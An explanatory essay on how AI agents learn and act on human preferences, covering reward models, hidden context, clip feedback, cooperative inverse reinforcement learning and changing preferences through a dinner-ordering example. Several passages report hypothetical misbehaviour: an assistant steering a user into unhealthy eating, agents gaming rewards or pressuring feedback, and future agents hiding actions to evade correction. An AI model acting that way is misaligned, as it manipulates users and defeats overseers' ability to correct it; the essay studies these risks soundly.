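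Unlike people, the models can receive instructions about what to value. Abels and colleagues wrote 23 profiles with definite priorities and compared the inferred weights with those priorities. The weights broadly followed the instructions but varied between games. An instruction to care only about the environment should give it a weight of 1. The average inferred weight was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. This check is imperfect, because a low weight could mean either that the inference failed or that the model did not follow its instructions.

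Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models had exactly the preferences in their instructions, even when the researchers fitted errors separately under that assumption. It also generally did better than assuming almost perfect decisions. This is good evidence that estimating both is useful for prediction, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish a unique way to separate preferences from errors. Their priors favour explanations with few errors, so when a value and an error could explain a choice equally well, the method tends to attribute the choice to the value.

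## Missing context in the comparisons that train language models

People's choices also help to train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters read a prompt and two possible responses, and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score any response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores.

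Developers usually fit the reward model with logistic choice, the formula the household agent used for steak and salad. For each comparison, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log P(chosen response)

where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen response scores 1 more than the rejected one, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 less, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

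The reward model's input is normally just the prompt and a response, with nothing about who the rater was or what they wanted the response for. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of someone who asks why the sky is blue. One answer is better for a reader who wants the science, and another for a five-year-old. They report that raters may agree on only about 65 per cent of comparisons. Two raters would agree that often if, for every pair of responses, 77 per cent of raters preferred one and 23 per cent preferred the other.

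Pitis and his co-authors borrow a distinction from Sen, who called a value judgement *basic* if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many comparisons, perhaps most, require raters to make judgements that are not basic. For example, "steak is better than salad" is not basic for someone whose appetite depends on lunch.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater followed or a random lapse. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its raters come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid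 programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Suppose raters choose between salad and steak for dinner. Sixty per cent value salad at 1 and steak at 0, while the other 40 per cent value steak at 10 and salad at 0. If everyone chooses the dish they value more, salad wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward is 0.41 higher for salad than for steak. An agent that maximises this reward serves everyone salad, which gives an average value of 0.6. Serving everyone steak would average 4, and giving each person their favourite would average 4.6.

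More comparisons would not correct the mistake. If the steak lovers valued steak at only 0.5, they would make the same choices, but steak's average value would be 0.2 and salad really would be the better dish on average. No method can rank the dishes correctly in both cases, because the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from such comparisons fails in some case.

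Real raters make errors, and how often they make them gives some information about how strongly they feel. If each rater followed logistic choice, the salad lovers would choose salad only 73 per cent of the time, while the steak lovers would almost never choose it. Salad would then win 44 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward would correctly favour steak. But salad would also win 44 per cent in a group where 40 per cent value salad 10 more than steak and the rest value steak about 2.7 more than salad. The fitted reward would again favour steak, although salad has the higher average value in that group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, even with errors of this kind, nobody can reliably learn the ranking by average value without information about the raters.

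Average value is not obviously the right aim either. Calculating it means assuming that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. This objection is weaker if the 60 and 40 per cent are one diner's evenings after heavy and light lunches, since the diner can compare them.

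### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted reward ranks options by their *Borda count*, a score used in voting. If every pair is equally common in the data, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option.

With two dishes, the winner is the one that most raters choose. A third dish can change the result. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank salad first, then steak, then soup, and 40 per cent rank steak first, then soup, then salad:

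| | Beats salad | Beats steak | Beats soup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Steak | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Soup | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward is about 0.3 higher for steak than for salad, although most raters prefer salad. If the data didn't include soup, salad would have the higher reward. Adding soup violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as adding frogs' legs did, but soup gives no information about the kitchen.

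Salad could also have the higher average value. This would happen if the majority valued their first, second and third choices at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority valued theirs at 2, 1 and 0. Salad would average 6 and steak 1.4, but the choices and the fitted reward would stay the same. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the salad lovers claimed to prefer soup to steak, steak's average would fall to 40 per cent and salad would win.

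Options that are nobody's favourite do badly under this rule even if everyone likes them. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example, restated here with dinners. On three evenings, steak is worth 1, 1 and 0, salad 0, 0 and 1, and soup 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Soup has the highest total, 2.6, but is never the best dish. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, steak gets 4 points, soup 3 and salad 2, so the fitted reward favours steak.

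The fitted reward ranks options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. Small differences in mood might do this, but in the first example steak's value varies ten times as much as salad's. Real reward models are also trained on far fewer comparisons than the theorem assumes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that sparse data, and the need to generalise to new prompts and responses, obscure the voting rule in practice. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which sort of error to expect than for predicting a particular model's scores.

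### Detecting the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method for detecting hidden context, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean and a variance for each response. A steak that loses to poor dishes 40 per cent of the time but beats excellent ones 40 per cent of the time would get a large variance, because no single score could fit both results. With only two dishes and a 60 to 40 split, the method could not detect hidden context, because two fixed scores would fit the split as well as two ranges would.

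To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses)

A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from something missing from the input. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which question the rater had answered. When they trained on the two halves separately, r² was 0.89 and 0.77, and on the combined data it fell to 0.53. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop is informative, but a single value is hard to interpret, because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from one of the halves in the other.

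They also looked at *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. Judging each response by the low end of the range of scores from the second version cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68 to 66 per cent. This caution is useful when one of the possible scores represents serious harm. It is less useful for ordering dinner, because a large variance shows that people disagree about steak without showing that lunch is the reason.

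### Giving the reward model the context

Pitis and his co-authors propose identifying the context first and then judging the responses in that context. They prove that the error in the estimated difference between two responses is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ error in judging for the true context + difference caused by assuming the wrong context

For example, suppose steak has a true lead of 2 for a hungry diner. The model estimates a lead of 1.5 for hungry diners and −2 for full ones, and wrongly treats this diner as full. Its total error is 4, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging hungry diners and 3.5 from assuming the wrong context. A model that judged well in every context would make only the second error, which could be fixed by asking whether the diner had eaten lunch.

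To test how well models judge responses in a given context, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and the same two responses, but a different context changes which response is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins is better for a nutrition class, and the one about sales is better for a business competition. In small checks, people agreed with at least 95 per cent of the labels.

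Without the context, every model got about half of these comparisons right, as the design guarantees. When given a short statement of what mattered, a reward model with 7 billion parameters got 87 per cent right. Further training on similar examples raised this to 98.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. The extra training also raised accuracy from 68 to 79 per cent on another group's test, which also supplied context.

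The gains were much smaller on real people's choices between chatbot answers, where nobody had recorded the context. When GPT-4 inferred the context from the prompt and the two answers, the further-trained model's accuracy rose only from 77 to 78 per cent. It rose to 91 per cent when GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, but a reward model in use would not have that information. Several past choices by the same user are a more realistic source of context. For five invented users simulated by GPT-4, a profile inferred from 32 choices raised average accuracy from 53 to 76 per cent, close to the 80 per cent reached with the true profile.

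### Later attempts to use context

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to label the context of every comparison. The system first learns several reward functions from comparisons without context labels, then learns how much weight to give each function in a given context. For dinner, one function might favour filling food and another light food, and the weights would depend on what the person ate for lunch. The second stage needed only 50 examples with context for each quality a user might care about, such as humour or scientific rigour. On the test set from Pitis and colleagues, average accuracy was 82 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a single reward function. When the first stage used other datasets, the advantage shrank to between one and four percentage points, so much of the larger gain may depend on training data that resemble the test.

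Another approach is to include a user's past choices in the reward model's input so that it can infer what they have in common. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that choices alone are not enough for a model to adapt to new kinds of rater, but that adding how long each choice took helps. A quick choice often indicates a strong preference, and strength of preference is the information missing from the comparison between mild salad lovers and keen steak lovers.

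Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a more basic problem when they swapped the labels on users' past choices, so that every chosen response appeared as the rejected one. A model that had learned each user's taste should often have changed its predictions, but 86 per cent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, since in one case including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48 to 97 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about. In the dinner example, a similar agent would know that someone has often chosen between steak and salad but not which they chose.

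Their alternative adjusts a small part of the reward model for each user, moving it towards the features of each chosen response and away from those of the rejected one. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

Current assistants have similar trouble when they write their own answers. In *PairPref* (2026), Lu, Wu and Zhang gave eight models a user's stored preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for following the preference. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop.

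Across 1,227 such pairs, the models wrote suitable answers to both situations in only 4 to 18 per cent of pairs, and followed the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent. These figures exclude pairs with an answer that covered both possibilities without choosing, and another language model graded the answers. The models did much better when choosing from a list, with up to 66 per cent of pairs correct, so they could often recognise a suitable answer that they did not write. Similarly, an agent that stores "likes steak" may still order steak tonight even if it has a record of what the person ate for lunch.

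### What a rater judges in a short clip

So far, raters have compared complete responses. When an agent takes many steps, raters may instead compare short clips of its behaviour. Learning from these comparisons requires an assumption about what the raters are judging in each clip.

Suppose two clips each show an agent ordering dinner and the diner eating it, and both end before the bill arrives. In one clip the dinner is steak, which gives 5 units of enjoyment and will cost 4. In the other it is salad, which gives 3 and will cost 1. Under the simplest assumption, raters judge the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. They would therefore prefer the steak clip, 5 to 3, although the whole dinner is worth 1 with steak and 2 with salad.

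Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total possible from its end)

The best possible dinner is worth 2, so ordering steak has a regret of 2 − (5 − 4) = 1 and ordering salad has a regret of 0. In the paper's own example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

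Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that a regret model assumes the rater knows what will happen next and what the best decisions are. They propose the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the reward in the clip to whatever future reward the rater expects, rightly or wrongly. The assumptions give different results for the same two clips:

| What the rater judges | Steak clip | Salad clip | Choice |
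|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 5 | 3 | steak |
| Regret (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | salad |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting the true bills | 1 | 2 | salad |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting both bills to cost 1 | 4 | 2 | steak |

An agent can misjudge the rater's tastes if it makes the wrong assumption about how the rater chooses. If the rater chooses the salad clip because of the bills, an agent that assumes partial return will conclude that the rater enjoys salad more. It will then order salad even when someone else is paying. If the rater chooses steak because they think it is cheap, an agent that assumes regret and knows the real prices will conclude that steak is at least 3 units more enjoyable than salad. The real difference is 2, so the agent will keep ordering steak even though it is not worth its price.

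An agent that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the second choice to a mistaken belief about the bill, but it cannot distinguish a cheap steak from a delicious one using these clips alone. Clips that continue past the bill would help, because the mistaken rater would choose steak in the short clips and salad in the long ones. Regret could not explain this change, since both lengths show the same decisions.

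Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, if a reward function and a set of expectations together reproduce all of a person's choices between clips, the reward function matches the person's goals, even if the expectations are wrong. One condition is that the person believes no clip has a permanent effect on the future, which excludes dinners with a risk of a fatal allergic reaction. The method also works if people judge clips by partial return, since the expected future value can be zero everywhere. But the agent has to learn the person's expectations as well as the rewards.

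Knox and colleagues show that partial return can fail even with unlimited data. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But if the reward for each step is −1, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, and if it is +1, the best policy may be to avoid the goal forever. They prove that regret does not have this problem.

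They also collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid, after learning how many dollars each event would earn or cost. Regret predicted the choices slightly better than partial return. It typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 for partial return and 50 for guessing. When there was little data, reward functions learned with regret also led to good driving more often than those learned with partial return. The game was fairly simple and people knew its rules, so the experiment did not test the effect of the mistaken beliefs that worry Marklund and Van Roy.

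### Changing how raters choose

Instead of looking for a choice model that fits raters, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters fit the model. They used similar grid games and attempted to change how people compared clips without changing what they wanted. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these, and a third set simply answered a different question. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model, first in an untreated group and then in the treated one:

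| Change | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 49 → 75 | 56 → 76 |
| Training, same game | 54 → 76 | 69 → 75 |
| Training, then a different game | 60 → 86 | 73 → 73 |
| Changing the question | 55 → 65 | 70 → 69 |

Showing participants the numbers worked well but is not practical, because calculating them requires knowing the reward function. Training is practical, but its effect did not always carry over to a new game. Participants taught to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate than those taught partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired.

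Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards judging by partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly increased agreement with another. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

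The learned reward functions also usually improved. The main exception was training people to use partial return in the same game, which made their choices fit the model better but still led to poor reward functions. The researchers traced this at least partly to the problem of adding a constant to every step. Participants taught partial return also agreed less with the rule they had learned, rating their agreement at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret.

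These methods could help a household agent that asked its diner to compare clips of whole evenings, since the agent could also ask whether to count the bill. They are less relevant to most current language-model training, where raters compare single responses and the different ways of judging a clip usually give the same result. They also do not reveal missing context, since a rater who follows the rule perfectly may still have had a heavy lunch that nobody recorded.

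Raters may also change their answers because they know they are training a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach a system the norms they wanted it to follow. A diner who usually orders steak might choose salad in every comparison for this reason. An agent that treated those choices as ordinary dinner orders would misjudge what the diner likes to eat, though it might correctly learn what the diner wants it to encourage.

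## Acting for a person whose preferences change

Agents that can order dinner are already on sale. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, after previously offering them only on a $100 plan. The company tests its agents on everyday tasks, including ordering groceries.

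Suppose someone tells such an agent at breakfast to order salad for dinner, then asks for steak at seven in the evening. If the person had expected a heavy lunch but missed it, the two requests hardly conflict. At breakfast they would have agreed that steak is better after a missed lunch, and the agent only lacked a fact about lunch. The case is harder if the person said at breakfast, "salad, whatever I say tonight". The person has then judged the same dinner in two ways, and more facts about lunch will not settle which judgement the agent should follow.

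### The value of asking

Learning a person's fixed preferences is easier than acting for someone whose preferences change. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats helping someone as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the reward given by the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The robot starts with a prior over the possible functions and updates it as it watches the person act. Its objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns.

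Learning a person's preferences in order to help them is different from copying their reward function. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. A person who knows that the robot is learning may also act differently in order to teach it.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, the person would do best to make two staples. But a robot that saw this would probably infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own work, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary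 inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it doesn't account for people who choose their actions to teach the robot.

The robot can also ask questions. Take the diner from the restaurant example, who values steak at 3 and salad at 1 when hungry, and steak at 0 and salad at 2 when full. If the agent thinks she is hungry with probability p, steak is worth 3p on average and salad 2 − p. If it asks her and she answers correctly, it can always order the better dish, which is worth 2 + p on average. The gain from asking is therefore

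2 + p − (the larger of 3p and 2 − p)

which works out at twice the probability of whichever state is less likely:

| Probability that she is hungry | Value of the best guess | Value after asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

If each interruption annoys her by 0.3, the agent should ask in the first two cases and just order steak in the third. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a related analysis of a robot that a person can switch off, finds that making a robot more uncertain than necessary makes it less useful. The same would be true of an agent that ignored a record of her lunch and put the probability that she is hungry at 0.5 when the record implied 0.9. It would ask every evening, annoying her by 0.3 for information worth 0.2.

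People don't always answer correctly. Suppose her answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because the agent asks in the afternoon. When the agent is completely unsure whether she is hungry, asking is still worth 0.6. When it is 90 per cent sure that she is hungry, asking is worth nothing, because even if she says she is full, the probability that she is hungry falls only to 0.69 and steak is still the better bet. The agent would order steak anyway, because in this approach it treats her answer as evidence about her reward, not as an instruction it must follow.

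The original theory also assumed that the person acts rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to calculate the best policies, which also lets designers relax that assumption. In the larger problems the researchers solved, the simulated person still taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

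*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the approach replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. This is an improvement when the evidence can correct a poor prior, as it can for how much a diner likes soup. It helps less in deciding whether hunger is a reason to eat steak or a temptation (Models B and C), because the diner's orders alone would never change the agent's prior on that question.

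### Appetites that are easy to satisfy

Another limitation of the game is that the person's reward function never changes. A designer can deal with hunger by including it in the state, but someone who gives up meat for good has a different reward function. The agent itself may also cause such a change.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger, dinner earns a reward of at most 3 when the diner's level is 8 after a heavy lunch, but 32 when it is 4. An agent that counted only the reward from dinner could therefore score higher by cancelling lunch. This is easy to correct by counting the rise in drive from skipping lunch as a loss of 32, which cancels the whole gain. Changes in taste are harder to correct for, because the person may be glad of them afterwards.

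Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

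To study such cases, the paper extends the usual model of reinforcement learning so that the person's reward function can change from step to step, partly because of what the agent does. In a simple dinner version, a diner starts out rating a burger at −2 and a salad at 1. The day after eating a burger, the diner craves another and rates burgers at 3 and salads at 0. The craving goes away after an evening without a burger. Without the agent, the diner would eat salad every night.

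If each dinner counts by the diner's preferences on that evening, a week of salads is worth 7. A week of burgers is worth −2 + 6 × 3, or 16, so the agent serves burgers. This pays off as soon as the agent plans three evenings ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the agent should maximise, and the burger example shows how much depends on the choice:

| Whose preferences count | What the agent serves | Main objection |
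|---|---|---|
| Those of each evening | Burgers | The agent gains by changing the diner |
| Those at the end of the week | Burgers | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those at the start | Salad | The diner can never change their mind |
| Those the diner would have had without the agent | Salad | The agent cannot help the diner's tastes improve |
| Those of each evening, but the agent may not change them | Salad | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
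| Tonight's, ignoring all later evenings | Salad | The agent cannot plan, and may cause later harm |
| One privileged set, such as the diner's reflective preferences | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set the diner could come to have | Salad | Any one set can veto an improvement |

The diner's starting preferences seem to give the right answer here, salad, but they are a poor standard if the diner already has the craving when the agent arrives. The agent would then serve burgers forever, and would bring the craving back if the diner ever lost it. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

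Reflective preferences are what a person would want if they were better informed or free of certain biases. They seem a natural way to decide between the person's preferences at breakfast and in the evening, but somebody has to work out what they are. Evans and colleagues did so by treating a person's undiscounted preferences as the real ones. Even if that judgment is correct, the agent can still change the person. If the man would want, on reflection, to become a poet, he still ends up hating it.

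Making the agent plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that considers only one or two evenings has no reason to create the burger craving, but one that considers only the present will tend to use clickbait, which wins attention now and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead would let the agent take that loss into account. The paper also proves that, in a simple class of cases where a change in preferences is permanent, an agent scored on current preferences will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward is higher afterwards.

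The researchers themselves propose the most cautious standard. Under every set of preferences the person could come to have, they must rate the agent's action at least as highly as having no agent. Suppose the kitchen adds a bean burger, which the diner rates at 2 normally and 1 during a craving. Both ratings are higher than those for salad, so the agent may serve it. But if the diner was already eating burgers every night, the standard could rule out a return to salad because the diner would rate it lower during a craving, however much they had once wanted to eat better.

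No standard can tell good influence from bad using the ratings alone. If the burgers were olives, with the same ratings, most people would say the diner had learned to like olives. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, some of which seem sinister or helpful depending on the story told about the same mathematics. The examples are invented, so they show how each standard can fail but not how often. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they haven't first agreed on a theory.

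### Letting feedback adjust the reward

Another approach is to let the person correct the reward over time. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn more from the measured consequences of their actions and less from experts who judge those actions in advance. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Other signals include cost, hunger and health measurements.

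They propose that a neural network combine such signals into a reward, depending on what the user has asked for. A request to "improve my fitness" might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals. For dinner, the reward might be

reported enjoyment + w × hours of sleep

Suppose steak scores 8 for enjoyment and is followed by 6 hours of sleep, while salad scores 6 and is followed by 7.5 hours. If w, the weight on each hour of sleep, is 1, steak totals 14 and salad 13.5, so steak is chosen. If the diner complains of being tired all week and the network raises w to 2, salad totals 21 and steak 20, so salad is chosen. That one complaint changes every later order, so a small amount of feedback can direct a lot of learning.

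In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) objects that a capable agent could score well on any such reward in ways that nobody wants. It could raise the step count by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. If the user's feedback is part of the reward, the agent can gain by pressuring the user to give good feedback. Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination of signals does not help if every combination has this problem.

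Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. They say people could correct a bad reward at the first signs of concern, long before the agent did serious damage, much as managers change a target when they see employees gaming it. They do not claim this guarantees perfect alignment. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research.

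Byrnes agrees that correction works with today's agents, because developers can switch off an agent that misbehaves, change its reward and try again. Correction would stop working once an agent could foresee it and plan around it, for example by hiding what it was doing. This argument is about future agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks current language models are different because they get most of their behaviour from human writing, so the argument applies only weakly to an agent like Dots.

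In the discussion below the essay, one reader suggests that developers will have to solve the problem anyway, since an agent that cheats on its reward would not be worth much. Byrnes replies that an owner could hold back the reward until the work had clearly succeeded, say when the money was in the bank. Such an agent could be very profitable and still seize control of the reward as soon as it could. Another reader expects patches to work up to some level of capability, and thinks the important question is whether they fail before or after AI can do reliable alignment research. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind, but says nobody has a plan for one yet.

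A dinner agent can't force anyone to exercise, but it could game its reward in milder ways. If it chooses when to ask how dinner was, it could learn to ask straight after dessert and never the next morning. The household can prevent this by fixing the time of the question. An objective that the agent can fully meet would also reduce the gain from such tricks. Both fixes should work well for an agent that orders food, but neither resolves Byrnes's worry about much more capable agents.

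### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so it is a mistake for the agent to try to satisfy those preferences without asking where they come from, as it has done so far. An agent that knows only that a person prefers salad to steak does not know whether the person is saving money, eating less red meat or being polite to a vegetarian guest.

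The reason for a choice matters when circumstances change. Suppose two diners always order salad on weeknights, one to save money and the other to avoid red meat. If an employer is paying tonight, the agent should consider steak for the first diner but stay with salad, or perhaps suggest fish, for the second. Both diners have the same record of orders, so an agent that stored only a preference for salad would treat them alike.

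The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* the options separately by each value, such as health, enjoyment or good manners. They then *commensurate* the results, weighing the values against each other in that context, and finally *decide*. The weighing may not produce a complete ranking. Someone choosing between a poor but free country and a rich but repressive one may find neither better, without thinking them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, a small bonus would settle the choice, but here it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or ranked. An agent that recognised such a gap should leave the choice to the person.

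Learning these reasons from choices alone would be at least as hard as learning preferences. The paper suggests that language models could help, since they have learned from human writing how people use words such as "healthy" and "helpful". It also suggests assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. This might favour the breakfast instruction over an order placed in a hurry at seven. But a person who has just eaten breakfast may think for a long time and still misjudge how hungry they will be.

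De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. People care about many things that their behaviour has never revealed. For example, almost everyone would object to a scorpion in the bedroom, although few have ever had to remove one. Others can predict this because they know that people value their health and believe that scorpions are dangerous. In the paper's terms, the value of an outcome is

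V(outcome) = its value for its own sake + its impact on other things the person values

where the impact is the difference the outcome makes, in the person's own view, to the expected value of those other things.

Suppose a diner values a late steak at 2 for its own sake and a good night's sleep at 10. The diner believes the chance of sleeping well is 0.6 after a late steak and 0.9 otherwise. The steak's impact through sleep is 10 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −3, so the steak is worth 2 − 3 = −1 overall and the diner turns it down. On holiday, when a good night's sleep is worth only 4, the impact shrinks to −1.2 and the steak is worth 0.8. An agent that knew why the diner avoided steak could predict this change without having seen any holiday dinners. It could also predict that the diner would avoid a late cheese fondue, even if no restaurant had ever offered one.

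Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can miss this structure. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, it may assign reward to being vaccinated, which leaves no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu. This is the same error as valuing salad for itself when its value comes from the health it is supposed to bring. However, De Font-Reaulx's proposal is theoretical, and an agent that used it would have to learn what the person believes as well as what they value.

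Those beliefs may be false. If late steaks do not affect the diner's sleep, the agent has to choose between the salad the diner wants and the steak they would want if they knew this. De Font-Reaulx raises this problem using the example of a smoker who wrongly believes that smoking is nearly harmless, but does not resolve it. At dinner, the agent can usually avoid choosing by telling the diner about the mistake and then ordering whatever they ask for.

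### Respecting the person's own judgement

An agent that follows a person's preferences does not need to approve of the reasons for them. If a diner avoids steak when the tablecloth is blue because of one bad meal years ago, the agent serves salad. An agent that acts on reasons would have to decide whether this one was good enough. It might also get the reason wrong, since people often know what they want for dinner without being able to explain why.

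Respecting a person's judgement can make an agent less accurate. When the diner in the asking example said that she was full, the agent calculated that she was probably hungry and ordered steak anyway. Ordering the salad would have left her worse off by about 0.8 on average. Many people would gladly accept that loss to have an agent that does what they say, and would find the more accurate agent unbearable. They also value making the decision themselves, which the numbers for steak and salad don't measure.

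Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that agents meet the standards of their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. That would be a reasonable safeguard if the negotiation took place, but the company that sells the agent may write the standards instead, and Carroll and colleagues note that economic incentives are often at odds with users' well-being. Following a diner's own orders, even erratic ones, may therefore be safer than following the seller's idea of what is good for the diner.

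This defence is weakest when the agent has shaped the preference. Someone who craves burgers because the agent kept serving them shows little independent judgement by asking for another. Respecting people's judgement therefore includes letting them form it independently, which an agent could fail to do even if it followed every order.

Respect for the person doesn't decide between the breakfast and evening judgements either, because both are the person's own. The agent can avoid many of these conflicts by asking at breakfast whether "salad tonight" is a guess or a rule. If it is a guess, the agent should follow the evening request. If it is a rule, the agent could remind the person of it in the evening and let them cancel it from the following day. This gives someone with a passing craving the protection they asked for, while someone who has really changed their mind misses one steak dinner,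 which leaves the hungry diner in these examples 2 units worse off.

The length of the delay should depend on what the rule is for. Before lifting a rule against nuts for someone with an allergy, the agent should wait more than a day and ask for a second confirmation, while for a rule about weeknight desserts it may need only to give a reminder. The agent should also refuse only what the person asked it to refuse. If the rule was not to order steak, it shouldn't hide the restaurant's phone number or cancel a table the person booked themselves.
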